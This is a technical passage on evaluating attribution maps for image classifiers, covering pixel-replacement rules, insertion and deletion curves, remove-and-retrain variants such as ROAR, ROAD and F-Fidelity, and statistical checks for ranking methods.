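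Picard and colleagues doubt that insertion's steadier rankings are a good reason to prefer it. They measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by the distance from its internal feature vector to that of the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. They argue that insertion mainly rewards methods that bring the image back to normal in the fewest steps. The same methods would then score best under many replacement rules, whichever pixels the classifier needs.

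The 80% is weak evidence for that explanation, plausible as it is. A good insertion curve rises early and stays high while most of the picture is still missing, so most of its area has to come from heavily altered images. A good deletion curve is high only at the start, so most of its area comes from nearly intact images. But the difference between two methods can come from a part of the curve that contributes little area. Suppose two deletion curves both average 0.6 over the first fifth of the removals, and afterwards one averages 0.02 and the other 0.05. The first fifth accounts for 88% of the first curve's area of 0.136 and 75% of the second's area of 0.16, yet the whole difference between the methods arises later, on heavily altered images. Deletion results can therefore depend on off-distribution images as much as insertion results do. Plotting the difference between the methods' curves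 at each step would show where it arises.

### A replacement built for one classifier

Picard and colleagues found that, among the standard replacement rules, those that removed more information also produced images further from the training data. They measured how much information a rule removed by how far the logits fell as the replacement covered more of the image.

Their alternative is to compute a blank image for each classifier. Just before its last layer, a network represents an image as a list of activations. If all of these are zero, the last layer receives no information, and the logits equal its fixed bias terms. The method searches for an image with this property:

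φ* = the phases φ that minimise ‖ f_ℓ(image with magnitudes r and phases φ) ‖².

Here f_ℓ gives the activations just before the last layer, and r contains the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset. Only the phases can change, which keeps the blank image somewhat closer to a natural one. The removed pixels then take their values from the blank image.

The resulting images look very different for different networks, which supports the claim that no fixed colour is neutral for all of them. On the ResNet50, the new rule gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying near the training data than the standard rules did. With the new rule, the fully replaced image favours a class only through the biases, which removes one objection to using black or grey.

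Nearly all the steps in an ordering test, however, use images that are partly original and partly replaced. Even if a blank image produces zero activations, the classifier may not respond sensibly to a mixture of that image and a photograph. Zero activations may also be far from those of any training image, because the distance to the nearest one equals the length of the shortest training image's activation vector. If we compare methods on several classifiers, each classifier has its own replacement rule, so a change in a method's rank could come from the classifier or from the replacement. The rule is a reasonable candidate for a comparison on one classifier, but a better trade-off doesn't show that the rule produces a more accurate ranking.

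### Rating a rule with the random ordering

Blücher and colleagues rate a replacement rule without running any attribution method. They remove components in random order and follow the softmax score of the class predicted for the original image. The average of this curve is the R-OMS score, short for reference-out-of-model-scope:

R = the average over k of E[Φ(image with k random components kept)].

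R is the area for the random ordering from the earlier procedure, and it is the same for insertion and deletion. A high R means that the classifier still recognises the original class in partly replaced images, rather than quickly losing confidence as pixels are randomly replaced.

They tested five replacement rules: the mean colour, patches from training images, a random colour taken from the image itself, classical inpainting and diffusion inpainting. Diffusion inpainting consistently had the highest R, and patches from training images had low values. They also varied the number and shape of the superpixels and the classifier. When they changed one choice at a time, R varied by 0.188 across replacement rules, 0.074 across numbers of superpixels, 0.055 across classifiers and 0.037 across superpixel shapes.

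The effect of superpixel size on R depended on how removed pixels were replaced. The three simple rules (mean colour, random colour and training-set patches) gave higher R with a few large superpixels, because many small ones scatter artificial edges over the picture. Both kinds of inpainting gave higher R with small superpixels, which are easier to fill plausibly. Superpixels that followed the outlines of objects raised R for the three simple rules, but this may not be an improvement, since the classifier can use the outline to identify what was removed.

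A high R does not by itself show that a rule is reliable, although Blücher and colleagues treat it as a sign of reliability. A rule that puts every pixel back unchanged would get the highest possible R, and a test based on it would measure nothing. A very weak blur would score almost as high. R combines how much information the rule leaves with how little it disturbs the classifier, so it can't distinguish a gentle rule from one that fails to remove information. In the husky example, the snow that the generator restores would raise diffusion's R.

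A low R is easier to interpret. When R was low in their experiments, the random ordering consistently outperformed established methods on both insertion and deletion. The tests then no longer measured whether a map had found relevant pixels, so we should exclude replacement rules that give a low R, whatever caused it to fall.

R also limits how far each test can separate the methods. The deletion area can't go below 0, so no method can improve on the random ordering by more than R. The insertion area can't go above 1, so no method can improve on it by more than 1 − R there. Across the strategies they tested, the spread between methods rose with R for deletion (a correlation of 0.88) and fell with R for insertion (−0.92). Their example with three methods shows the effect on rankings. Each cell lists the methods from best to worst, and IG stands for Integrated Gradients.

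| Rule | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Training-set patches (low R) | IG, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, IG |
| Diffusion inpainting (high R) | LRP, saliency, IG | IG, LRP, saliency |

Deletion with diffusion and insertion with training-set patches give the same ranking, and both tests have plenty of room. The two tests with little room also agree with each other, but on a different ranking. Small disturbances affect a ranking less when the test has more room, which is some reason to trust LRP's lead in the first ranking, but the agreement between tests doesn't prove it.

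### Subtracting deletion from insertion

Because a change in R affects the two tests in opposite directions, Blücher and colleagues add the improvements over the random ordering:

(insertion − R) + (R − deletion) = insertion − deletion.

They call this the symmetric relevance gain. Other papers use the same difference of areas, but this derivation gives a reason for using it, which is that R cancels. One formula in their preprint marks a high deletion area and a low insertion area as better. The labels in that formula are evidently swapped, because their description of the curves and their formula for the gain both use the usual, opposite directions.

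A random ordering has an expected gain of zero for any classifier and replacement rule, as long as both tests use the same rule and the first and last steps have equal weight. Its average insertion and deletion curves are mirror images, so they have the same area.

RISE's original pair of tests doesn't meet this condition, because it uses blur for insertion and black for deletion. If random orderings had an area of 0.5 with blur and 0.2 with black, they would get a difference of 0.3. The offset is the same for every method, so it doesn't change the ranking, but a reader could easily mistake 0.3 for a moderately good result.

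The random ordering's gain stays at zero when the replacement rule changes, but the gains of other orderings can change. In the earlier linear model, changing x2 from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the input (0.9, 0.4). With zeros as replacements, keeping only x1 gives a score of 0.9 and keeping only x2 gives 1.2. Counting just this middle step, ranking x2 first has a gain of 0.3 and ranking x1 first has a gain of −0.3. With 0.5 as the replacement, keeping only x1 gives 2.4 and keeping only x2 gives 1.7, so ranking x1 first now has the higher gain, 0.7.

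Even a consistent measure can give the best score to an ordering we don't want. With the earlier max function, the gain is lowest for ordering B (−0.1, against 0.1 for A and 0 for C), although only B starts with the smallest sufficient pair.

### Whether the disagreement is resolved

Blücher and colleagues tested the symmetric relevance gain on 40 strategies, which combined the five rules with four numbers of superpixels (from 25 to 5,000) and two versions of ResNet50. On 100 ImageNet images, they ranked six attribution methods and the random ordering. The strategies produced 17 different rankings by deletion, 23 by insertion and 7 by the gain. The remaining disagreements were between adjacent, low-ranked methods. The gain's values also varied less across strategies. For LRP, their standard deviation was about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the improvement on deletion and 0.11 for insertion.

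This is a substantial reduction, and some of the remaining disagreement may be harmless. The 40 strategies include two classifiers, and the best method may really differ between them. With 100 images, chance can also swap the ranks of two methods with nearly equal results. But Blücher and colleagues go further in the abstract of the journal version, stating that the gain "resolves the disagreement problem".

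Picard and colleagues repeated the test with ten rules and twelve methods, using 14,000 explanations for a ResNet50. They found that the ranking by symmetric relevance gain still changed with the rule, and they describe the gain as just as unstable as its two components. They attribute the difference between the studies to the first study's choice of rules, none of which, in their view, removes much information. That can't be the whole explanation, because both studies used the mean colour, and the first study's training-set patches quickly destroyed the classifier's confidence. The number of methods probably contributes too. Six methods form 15 pairs and twelve form 66, so the second study had many more chances for two similar methods to swap places.

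Blücher and colleagues present their final ranking, which uses the gain with classical inpainting, as consistent with deletion under diffusion inpainting. Most of the pattern carries over, including saliency's lead over Integrated Gradients. But Shapley values computed with the mean colour rank above LRP on the gain (0.40 to 0.35) and slightly below it on deletion (0.20 to 0.21).

The evidence supports using the gain to reduce one source of disagreement, the shift in the random ordering's score. The choice of replacement rule can still affect the results, as the linear example shows in principle and the second experiment showed in practice, so using the gain doesn't justify relying on a single rule.

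### A procedure for choosing

Sometimes the question determines what should replace a removed pixel. If we want the smallest relevant set for a stated replacement distribution, we should test with that distribution even if the altered images look strange.

If we want to know more generally which pixels the classifier relies on, no single rule is adequate, and we should choose several before looking at any method's results. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone who can pick the setup afterwards can make a case for almost any method. We can check each rule in two ways using only the classifier and the random ordering. First, the fully replaced image shouldn't produce a confident prediction, least of all for the class we are following. Second, the random curve should fall gradually. If it stays near the original score until almost everything is replaced, the rule probably leaves too much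 information. If it collapses after the first few replacements, the classifier is probably reacting to the alterations. Both checks depend on the size of the components, so we should run them at the size the comparison will use.

We should use at least two of the rules that pass, and they should have different weaknesses. Mean colour and classical inpainting both take little compute, and they differ in that the first ignores the surrounding pixels while the second continues them. Dropping patches is a useful third option on transformers that allow it. Diffusion inpainting is worth adding if there is enough computing time, but it shouldn't be the only rule, since it can restore the evidence that a correct map removes. If one of the attribution methods uses a replacement rule internally, at least one of the test's rules should differ from it.

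For each rule, we use the same replacements for insertion and deletion, and report both areas, their difference, and the area for a random ordering. We say that one method beats another only if it does so under every rule we selected. If the order of two methods changes with the rule, as it does for saliency and gradient × input in the linear example, we should report that the result depends on the rule. Averaging the ranks across rules would hide this, and the average would change with the rules we selected.

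## Retraining the classifier, and ways to avoid it

Using several replacement rules shows whether a result depends on the rule, but every rule still has the classifier score images unlike those in its training data. Another approach is to keep a simple replacement rule and adapt the classifier to it.

### Remove and retrain

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known retraining method, ROAR ("remove and retrain").

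1. Train a classifier and compute a relevance map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked t% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier with the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy is better, because it suggests that the map found the informative pixels.
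5. Repeat the training several times, and repeat the whole procedure for other values of t, for each method and for a random ordering.

The case for retraining rests on one comparison by Hooker and colleagues. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images and not from missing information.

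The ROAR experiments used ImageNet and datasets of food and bird photographs, and removed the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels ranked highest by each of 18 methods. A reverse test kept the top-ranked pixels and replaced the rest. Together, the two tests required 540 altered datasets with five networks trained on each, or 2,700 training runs. Few others have the computing resources for that. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three runs each, which took 120 training runs on the small images of CIFAR-10, and left out ImageNet because of the computation required.

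Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than the random ordering, on every dataset and at every removal level. SmoothGrad didn't help. Only two of its variants clearly beat the random ordering: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Later work has traced much of this result to the test itself, which made several of the most popular methods look useless for finding important pixels.

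### A new classifier can use other features

ROAR measures what a new classifier can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original classifier used. In the earlier example, two features are equal in every training image and the classifier computes f(x1, x2) = x1, so a correct map ranks x1 first. After we replace x1 and retrain, the new classifier predicts the label from x2 with no loss of accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct map a poor score.

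Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one the maps explain, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. They add that redundancy would show up as a sudden drop once the last copy of the information is gone. This is a reasonable way to interpret a drop, but it doesn't help interpret a flat curve, which may mean that the map is bad or that the image contains redundant information.

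Their own validation experiment shows how far the two questions can diverge. They generated data with 16 features,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label 1 if z > 0,

where a and d are fixed vectors, z is the signal, η is noise shared by all the features and ε is separate noise for each one. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features carry the signal. They fitted a linear model by least squares and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the other twelve features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early. With ROAR, it stayed level until the test had removed 75% of the features, and they count this as a success for ROAR.

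However, the fitted weights are proportional to

a − d · (a·d)/(|d|² + 0.01),

and for the twelve features without signal, the second term is generally not zero. The model uses them to subtract the shared noise. Removing them really does damage this model, so the test without retraining gave the right answer about the model, while ROAR gave the right answer about the data.

### The removed region can reveal the class

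Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR paints over it in grey. The new classifier only has to learn that a grey patch on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays at 100%, so ROAR gives the good map the worst possible score.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, which gives this example, calls the effect class information leakage and separates it from the information in the remaining pixels. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Then

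I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that the altered image conceals.

In the left-or-right example, the class carries one bit of information. Once the object is removed, the remaining pixels contribute nothing and the mask contributes one bit. Grey paint leaves the patch visible, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If an ideal fill hid the patch completely, the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which is correct for a map that marks all the evidence.

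Leakage can also be large on real images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained only on the masks, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A second small network could identify the pixels filled with a fixed colour almost without error, so filling them this way hid very little of the mask.

A revealing mask keeps accuracy high, which makes the map look worse when ROAR removes the most relevant pixels first and better when it removes the least relevant first. The results for the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, whose masks reached the 80%, fit this pattern. It ranked last among four variants of Integrated Gradients when ROAR removed the most relevant pixels first, and best when ROAR removed the least relevant first.

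### Blurring a map can improve its score

A third objection, made in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026; first version 2023), starts from the data processing inequality. For a fixed image, processing a relevance map can't add information about the classifier unless the processing has access to the classifier. If processing without that access improves a map's ROAR score, a better score doesn't prove that the map contains more information about the classifier.

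Their proof uses an image of two random bits, where the label equals the first bit. The original map ranks either bit first, depending on the model. Retraining after removing the top-ranked bit gives an accuracy of at most 75%. They then process the map so that it always ranks the first bit on top. The processed map contains no information about the model, yet accuracy falls to 50%, a perfect ROAR result. The proof shows only that such processing can improve the score. Always ranking the second bit on top would have made the score worse, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

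Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to the attribution maps, a slight Gaussian blur and a maximum over neighbouring pixels. They tested each filter in 81 comparisons, covering three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the maximum filter in 74.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. Smoothing a noisy map may produce a better ordering, just as the average of ten noisy measurements is usually a better estimate even though it contains no more information than the measurements themselves. The inequality doesn't rule this out. The comparison of two random controls is harder to explain away. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area.

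| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither control uses any information about the classifier, but ROAR makes the rectangle look like an excellent method. A retrained network can reconstruct scattered gaps from their surroundings, whereas a large hole removes whole parts of the bird. Compact masks therefore score better under ROAR regardless of their content. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a result that hints at this. Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method under ROAR, but smoothing that method's maps removed the difference.

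The preference for compact masks may also explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad won in 2018, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects. A fair ROAR comparison would need a random control with masks as compact as those of the method being tested.

### The sign problem

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) point out that ROAR assumes a good relevance map finds every feature that could help predict the label. Only then would removing the top-ranked features leave nothing to learn from. But a relevance map describes what one model uses, and training doesn't guarantee that a model uses everything informative in the data.

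One violation of this assumption is easy to correct. ROAR removes pixels from the highest score down, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the image to the end, even if they lie on the object itself. Suppose "kite" and "eagle" have equal logits, and a wing-shaped region adds 1 to the "kite" logit and 2 to the "eagle" logit. The softmax probability of "kite" falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so the region gets a negative attribution for "kite" even though it supports that class. After ROAR has removed the positive pixels, a new classifier can still learn to recognise kites from the wing shape.

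Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The first ranks pixels by absolute value before removing them. The second keeps the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest and retrains, which tests only whether the map found features useful to the model. To save time, they also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which briefly trains the original network further. The fastest version changes only the final classification layer. They estimate that this is 100 times faster than full retraining when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs. It also keeps the test closer to the original model, because the hidden layers don't change.

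With 90% of the pixels removed, their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 reproduced the old finding that plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all do worse than chance under ROAR. Integrated Gradients was the best of the three on STL-10 but the worst on MNIST. In the tests that keep the top-ranked pixels, it came first on all three datasets. For the version that adapts only the final layer, the next table gives the area between the accuracy curve for keeping the top-ranked pixels and the curve for removing the pixels ranked highest by absolute value, so higher is better.

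| Dataset and classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet-B0 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, SwinT (a transformer) | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues take the first three rows as confirmation that their tests work, because theory led them to expect this order. That is partly circular, since the tests are meant to check such expectations. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage because its reference was the same as the test's replacement. The last row is more reassuring, because a test that simply favoured Integrated Gradients would not have put it behind SmoothGrad. They suggest it fell behind because the straight path from the reference to the image passes through a long region where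 the gradients carry little information, or because interactions between features cancel out along the path.

The sign problem can explain why the basic methods did worse than chance in the 2018 result, but not the large gap that remained between them and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues also tested squared maps, which rank pixels in the same order as absolute values do. Squaring lifted the basic methods only from below the random ordering to slightly above it. Keeping pixels instead of removing them doesn't stop the leak through the mask but makes it help the map's score, though a frozen network is less able to exploit the leak.

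### Hiding the mask instead of retraining

ROAD (remove and debias) addresses leakage through the replacement. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so ROAD solves them as one sparse linear system. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels from their exact match to the weighted average.

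*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* compares this fill with filling with a fixed colour, using eight methods on CIFAR-10. Each entry is the rank correlation between the method rankings from two versions of the test.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
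| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, retraining barely changes the ranking, so ROAD leaves it out. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

ROAD does save computation, but the evidence that it ranks methods correctly is weaker. Two tests can agree because they share a bias. Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with ROAD, and the blur improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than with ROAR. Hiding the mask from the classifier evidently doesn't remove the advantage of a compact mask. The two removal orders also correlate at only about 0.6, though some of the disagreement is legitimate because one order measures necessity and the other sufficiency.

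### Adapting the classifier once, with random masks

ROAR trains a different classifier for each attribution method. If we instead adapt a single classifier using masks that don't depend on any attribution map, we evaluate every method on the same classifier, and the masks used in training can't contain information about the class.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) fine-tune the classifier for their in-domain single-deletion score. They divide each image into 16 patches and replace one random patch in half of the fine-tuning images. They then test the classifier by deleting each patch in turn and recording the drop in the target class's logit. A method's score is the rank correlation between these 16 drops and the map's total relevance in each patch, averaged over the images. Because the test deletes one patch at a time, as in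 training, the classifier has been trained on the kind of image it is tested on.

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours, and its accuracy on intact images rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. The tuned network stayed close to the original, with an average difference of 0.049 in the softmax score of the target class, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. When the black patches were replaced with noise or blur and the network was tuned accordingly, the method rankings correlated with the black-patch ranking at 0.99 for noise and 0.96 for blur.

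The test achieves this unusual degree of independence from the replacement rule by solving an easier problem, since it removes only one patch at a time. This happens to work well for the earlier function max(0.6·x3, x1·x2) at (1, 1, 1). Removing x1 or x2 alone lowers the output by 0.4 and removing x3 alone changes nothing, so ordering B, which starts with the smallest sufficient pair, scores 0.87, while C scores 0 and A scores −0.87. For x1 OR x2 at (1, 1), however, removing either variable alone changes nothing, so the test can't distinguish them from a variable that the function ignores. The same problem arises for a classifier that recognises a dog by either of two features.

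The test also uses the result of occlusion as the ground truth, so an occlusion map computed on the tuned network with the same patches and the same fill would score a perfect 1. Integrated Gradients with a uniform reference scored highest among the general-purpose methods that Hesse and colleagues tested on ResNet-50, but it reached only 0.25. Adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients lowered its score, whereas a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked first on the same architecture in the ImageNet experiments of Cai and colleagues. One possible reason is that single deletion uses the same square patches for every map, so smoother maps gain nothing from their shape.

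F-Fidelity allows larger removals. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with random components removed, up to a share β of the total. The test then removes a random part of the top s components instead of all of them:

number removed = min(α·s, β·d),

where α is the chosen fraction and d the total number of components. With 196 patches, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the test removes 10 of the top 20 patches. From the top 100 it would remove 50, but the limit reduces this to 19. The result is the average loss of accuracy, and a second version removes components from outside the top s in the same way.

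To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took maps from one method and mixed in six levels of noise, from none to 100%. More noise should mean a worse map, so the correct ranking is known. The table scores the ranking of the six versions obtained by removing the most relevant components, from −1 for the correct order to 1 for the exact reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that removes a random part of the top components without fine-tuning.

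| Dataset and maps | No retraining | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR almost exactly reversed the correct order, ranking noise above the real map. This is the clearest evidence against using ROAR to rank methods. R-Fidelity does as well as F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement there comes from removing fewer components, and fine-tuning only makes a difference in the hardest case. Removing the least relevant components gave the correct order in every row, even with ROAR. But telling a map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than comparing two different methods.

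Because of the limit, F-Fidelity no longer tests whole sets. When it removes 19 of the top 100 patches at random, it measures how much a typical member of the set matters, and the 81 remaining patches may preserve the output. Zheng and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, the test can find the size of the most influential group of components. The components must fall into tiers of fixed size whose members are interchangeable, and the map must rank them by exact Shapley values. Under these assumptions, the result rises with s until s reaches the size of the top tier. It is certain to fall only once s exceeds both that size and β·d/α, which is about 39 patches in the example. A peak can therefore identify a top tier of 50 patches, but for a tier of 10, the peak could lie anywhere from 10 to 39.

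### When to adapt the model

If we want the relevant set of a particular classifier under a stated replacement rule, we should not retrain it, since even a small change to its weights may change the optimal set. The same applies when we audit a system already in use. In these cases, using several replacement rules, as described in the previous section, is better protection than retraining.

Full retraining is suited to measuring how much information about the label remains in a dataset after we remove certain parts. This is useful for selecting features or finding redundant ones, but we shouldn't use ROAR's accuracy to decide which attribution method is more faithful.

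Fine-tuning with random masks is worth considering if every reasonable replacement rule makes the random curve collapse. We should then tune one network for all the methods, using the same components, replacement and range of removals as the test. A test that removes whole regions chosen by a map can still produce holes that are rare among random masks, so the training and test masks match exactly only in special cases such as single deletion. We should also compute the relevance maps on the tuned network and claim only that the ranking holds for that network. If its predictions or maps differ noticeably from the original network's, the result doesn't carry over to the original.

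If the classifier is still being trained, the cleanest solution is to add random masking to its training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this when fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and the model that people use is also the one that the maps explain and the test uses. An image classifier trained with random patches removed would have the same advantage, and its developers could rerun the test for new attribution methods without further training.

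## From curves to a ranking that can be trusted

An ordering test gives one curve per method for every image, whether or not we adapt the classifier. A ranking compares the averages of these curves, which would have been different with other images or random replacements. Before we rank one method above another, we need to know how much of the gap between their averages could be due to chance.

### Noise from the draws and noise from the images

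If the replacement rule is random, a second run on the same image gives a slightly different area. Averaging over more draws reduces this noise. The gap between two methods also differs from image to image, and only more images help with that. Let s_draw be the standard deviation that a single draw adds to the measured gap, and s_image the standard deviation of the true gap across images. With n images and R draws per image, the standard error of the average gap is

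SE = √((s_image² + s_draw²/R) / n).

If s_image were 0.08 and s_draw were 0.06, one draw on each of 50 images would give a standard error of 0.014. Taking 64 draws per image would lower it only to 0.011, and further draws would barely change it. The same 3,200 draws, with one on each of 3,200 images, would lower it to 0.002. Macdonald and colleagues used 50 images with 64 draws each for STL-10 in 2019. If their noise was similar, more images with fewer draws each would have been a better use of the same classifier runs, unless the maps took long to compute.

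We can measure the noise within images by repeating the test on the same images. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* for Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of n pixels and correlates the change in output with the total relevance of the removed pixels. They computed it 100 times on each of 256 images and compared the variance within an image with the total variance. Noise made up a much larger share of the total variance when the test removed pixels than when it removed segments, especially on images of 224 by 224 pixels. A hundred random sets are a tiny sample of all possible sets of pixels, but they are more representative when the test removes segments and there are only a few to choose from.

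### Comparing two methods on the same images

The predicted class changes after slight damage to some images but survives heavy damage to others, whichever method chose the pixels. We should therefore compute the difference in area for each image and then average the differences. Suppose each method's area has a standard deviation of 0.10 across images, and the areas of the two methods have a correlation of 0.5. The per-image differences also have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 50 images, the standard error of the average difference is 0.10/√50, or 0.014, compared with 0.020 if we had tested each method on its own 50 images. With 1,000 shared images, the standard error is 0.003.

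To find the number of images in advance, we choose the smallest gap worth detecting. For a gap of 0.02, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.10/0.02)² ≈ 196.

A power of 80% means the test would detect a true gap of this size in four out of five experiments. With 50 images, the power would be about 29%, so the experiment would usually miss the gap.

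A detectable difference between two methods may still matter little for a single image. If the per-image differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the better method does better on only 58% of images. Gevaert and colleagues recommend reporting this share, called the probability of superiority. They used it to compare DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input through the network, with DeepSHAP, a slower method based on DeepLIFT. DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most measures, but DeepLIFT did better on most MNIST images by almost all measures.

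### Ten methods make 45 pairs

Ten methods form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the 45 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference at the 5% level would be 90%. The tests share methods and images, so they aren't independent, but the chance is still above 5%. Bonferroni's correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. Detecting the gap of 0.02 then takes about 420 images instead of 196. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection against false differences and finds at least as many differences.

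The corrected tests may not produce a complete ranking. For example, method A may clearly beat method C even though the tests cannot separate A from B or B from C. A table of pairwise gaps with confidence intervals shows this pattern, which a numbered list from 1 to 10 would hide.

Gevaert and colleagues found no single best method in their ImageNet demonstration. Most of their tests showed no significant difference between Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model to masked inputs, and the significant differences did not consistently favour either method. They kept Grad-CAM because it requires less computation. They then compared it with DeepSHAP, and each method scored better on some measures.

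### Controls that ignore the classifier

We should average the random control over several orderings per image so that it adds little noise. Almost any map that finds the object will beat this control. A model-blind control, such as an edge map, is harder to beat. An edge map scores each pixel by how sharply the brightness changes there, without using the classifier.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) showed why this control is useful. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested plain saliency, gradient × input, Deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP on all 10,000 test images, together with an edge map and 100 random orderings per image. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the mean colour or random colours. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input did best with the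 mean colour and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge map and Deep Taylor scored best and gradient × input scored worst.

The edge map succeeds because it gives flat areas low scores, and painting flat areas in the mean colour removes little that the classifier needs. A method that scores below an edge map may still be faithful, since the classifier could depend on edges. But if an edge map can get the top score on a test, other methods' high scores are little evidence that they reveal anything about this particular classifier.

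We can also check the methods by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and recomputing the maps. A map that barely changes can't be explaining what the network learned. Gevaert and colleagues counted a method as failing if the rank correlation between the two maps exceeded 0.2. XRAI, which scores regions by their Integrated Gradients, passed on MNIST but failed on other datasets, so we should run this check on the data we intend to use. We also have to choose the threshold, which they lowered to 0.05 for their ImageNet demonstration.

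### Whether the images agree on a ranking

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their checks on the measures from psychological testing, where researchers also lack a correct answer and ask whether different raters agree. Here each image acts as a rater that ranks the methods. Krippendorff's alpha summarises the agreement:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e.

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two images rank methods A, B and C as 1, 2, 3 and a third image ranks them as 2, 1, 3. D_o is the average squared difference between two images' ranks for the same method, which is 0.44. D_e is the average squared difference between any two of the nine ranks, which is 1.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.44/1.5, or 0.70. Alpha is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are random.

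The table shows the values Tomsett and colleagues found for their four methods, excluding the edge map. The first two rows are based on removing 100 pixels. The last row is based on the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the drop in score when only that pixel is replaced.

| Measure | Alpha, mean colour | Alpha, random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
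| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

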